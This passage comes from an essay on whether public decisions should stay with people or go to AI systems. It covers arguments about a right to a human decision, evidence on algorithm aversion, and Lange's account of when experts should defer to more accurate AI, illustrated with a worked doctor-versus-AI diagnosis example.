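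Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call the case for automation the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about people. Coglianese and Lai overstate it when they write that human failings "almost singlehandedly" make the case for AI in government. Their examples include the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, which has little bearing on benefit claims. Evidence that people decide badly also isn't evidence that a given system decides better. The comparison has to use software as institutions run it, including failures such as Michigan's fraud-detection system. Coglianese and Lai are more careful in their practical advice, which is that officials should check, case by case, whether a tool would improve on current practice.

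Huq reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets standards of accuracy, fairness, privacy and due process. Coglianese endorses this analysis in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, and suggests that people may eventually demand machine decisions. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) also concludes that a right to a human decision has failed to serve its purposes, including accuracy and dignity, but wants the law to protect human agency by other means. These critics reject a general right, but their arguments don't rule out keeping a particular decision with people for a specific reason.

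### What affected people prefer

Public support matters partly because new rights depend on it. Shany (2023) lists broad political support, along with moral claims and an analysis of the problem, among the ways lawmakers have justified new human rights.

In the 2025 meta-analysis described earlier, people preferred AI for some kinds of decision and a person for others, so the recent evidence doesn't show a general demand for human decisions. Most job applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI, but human recruiters still made the decisions, so that result is weak evidence of whether applicants would let an AI reject them.

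*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) distinguishes people who prefer a human even when they know the algorithm performs better from those who prefer a human without knowing which performs better. A survey that doesn't mention error rates can't separate these groups. Acting on a preference for human judgment can also lead to worse results. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective model for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents. People then chose where to look and found far fewer.

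People may also care how it feels to have a person or an AI decide their case. Huq doubts that a human decision is always more dignified, because a benefit claimant may find it humiliating to have a hurried stranger examine their failings. Others may find it humiliating to have no one to talk to. An office could let claimants choose between a person and an AI, but some who are cheating would choose whichever catches fewer cheats.

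### Should an expert defer to a better judge?

A person who keeps the decision still has to know what to do when a more accurate AI disagrees. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone if it is much better placed to know about a subject and can help them learn about it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, draws on Rico Hauswald's work on "artificial epistemic authorities" to argue that some AI systems may qualify. On this view, whether they qualify depends on how reliable they are, not on whether they have beliefs.

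Preemptionism is the view that an authority's judgment should replace your own reasons. Linda Zagzebski defends it for human authorities, and Lange describes a version for AI. The argument is that if the AI is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion will make you less accurate. Lange prefers the total evidence view, in which the AI's output is a weighty reason to add to your own.

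Suppose an AI gets 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right and a doctor gets 80% right, and their errors are unrelated.

| In 1,000 cases | Cases | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor agrees with the AI | 740 | 720 (97%) |
| Doctor disagrees | 260 | 180 (69%) |

If the doctor knows nothing beyond the two opinions, both views recommend siding with the AI, but they differ on how confident the doctor should be. A doctor who sets aside their own opinion will be 90% sure in every case, while one who weighs both will be only 69% sure when the opinions conflict, and may order another test before operating.

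Lange worries that preemptionism makes people assume an accurate system has considered everything, and leaves them with no reasons of their own if the system gives none. Under Lange's rule, an expert defers to a proven AI by default but withholds or reconsiders that deference if:

- the question lies outside the field in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors;
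- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the expert has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

A doctor whose only reason to disagree with the AI is a hunch should follow the AI, but one who has just learned of a symptom missing from the record should reconsider doing so. A strict preemptionist, who holds that the AI's judgment should replace the doctor's own, would follow the AI in both cases.

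The last exception is easy to abuse. Managers who overrode the hiring test may well have thought they had information the test didn't use, and their hires left sooner. Preemptionism might be the better policy for people who weigh evidence badly, including most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, even if weighing all the evidence is better in principle. Lange's rule also requires experts to know what the AI considered, so an institution that adopts the rule has to tell them. Lange expects the rule to maintain experts' skills by keeping them involved, but nobody has tested this, and people who defer by default may still get out of practice.

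Lange accepts that few current systems meet the conditions for deference, with well-tested medical imaging tools among the closest. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, arguing that AI can't have genuine expertise, so people have no duty to rely on it just because it is accurate. But people can have good reason to rely on a thermometer without considering it an expert.

An institution can defer to an AI about a fact without letting it make the decision. A judge may accept an AI's estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, but still has to decide whether that risk justifies jail.
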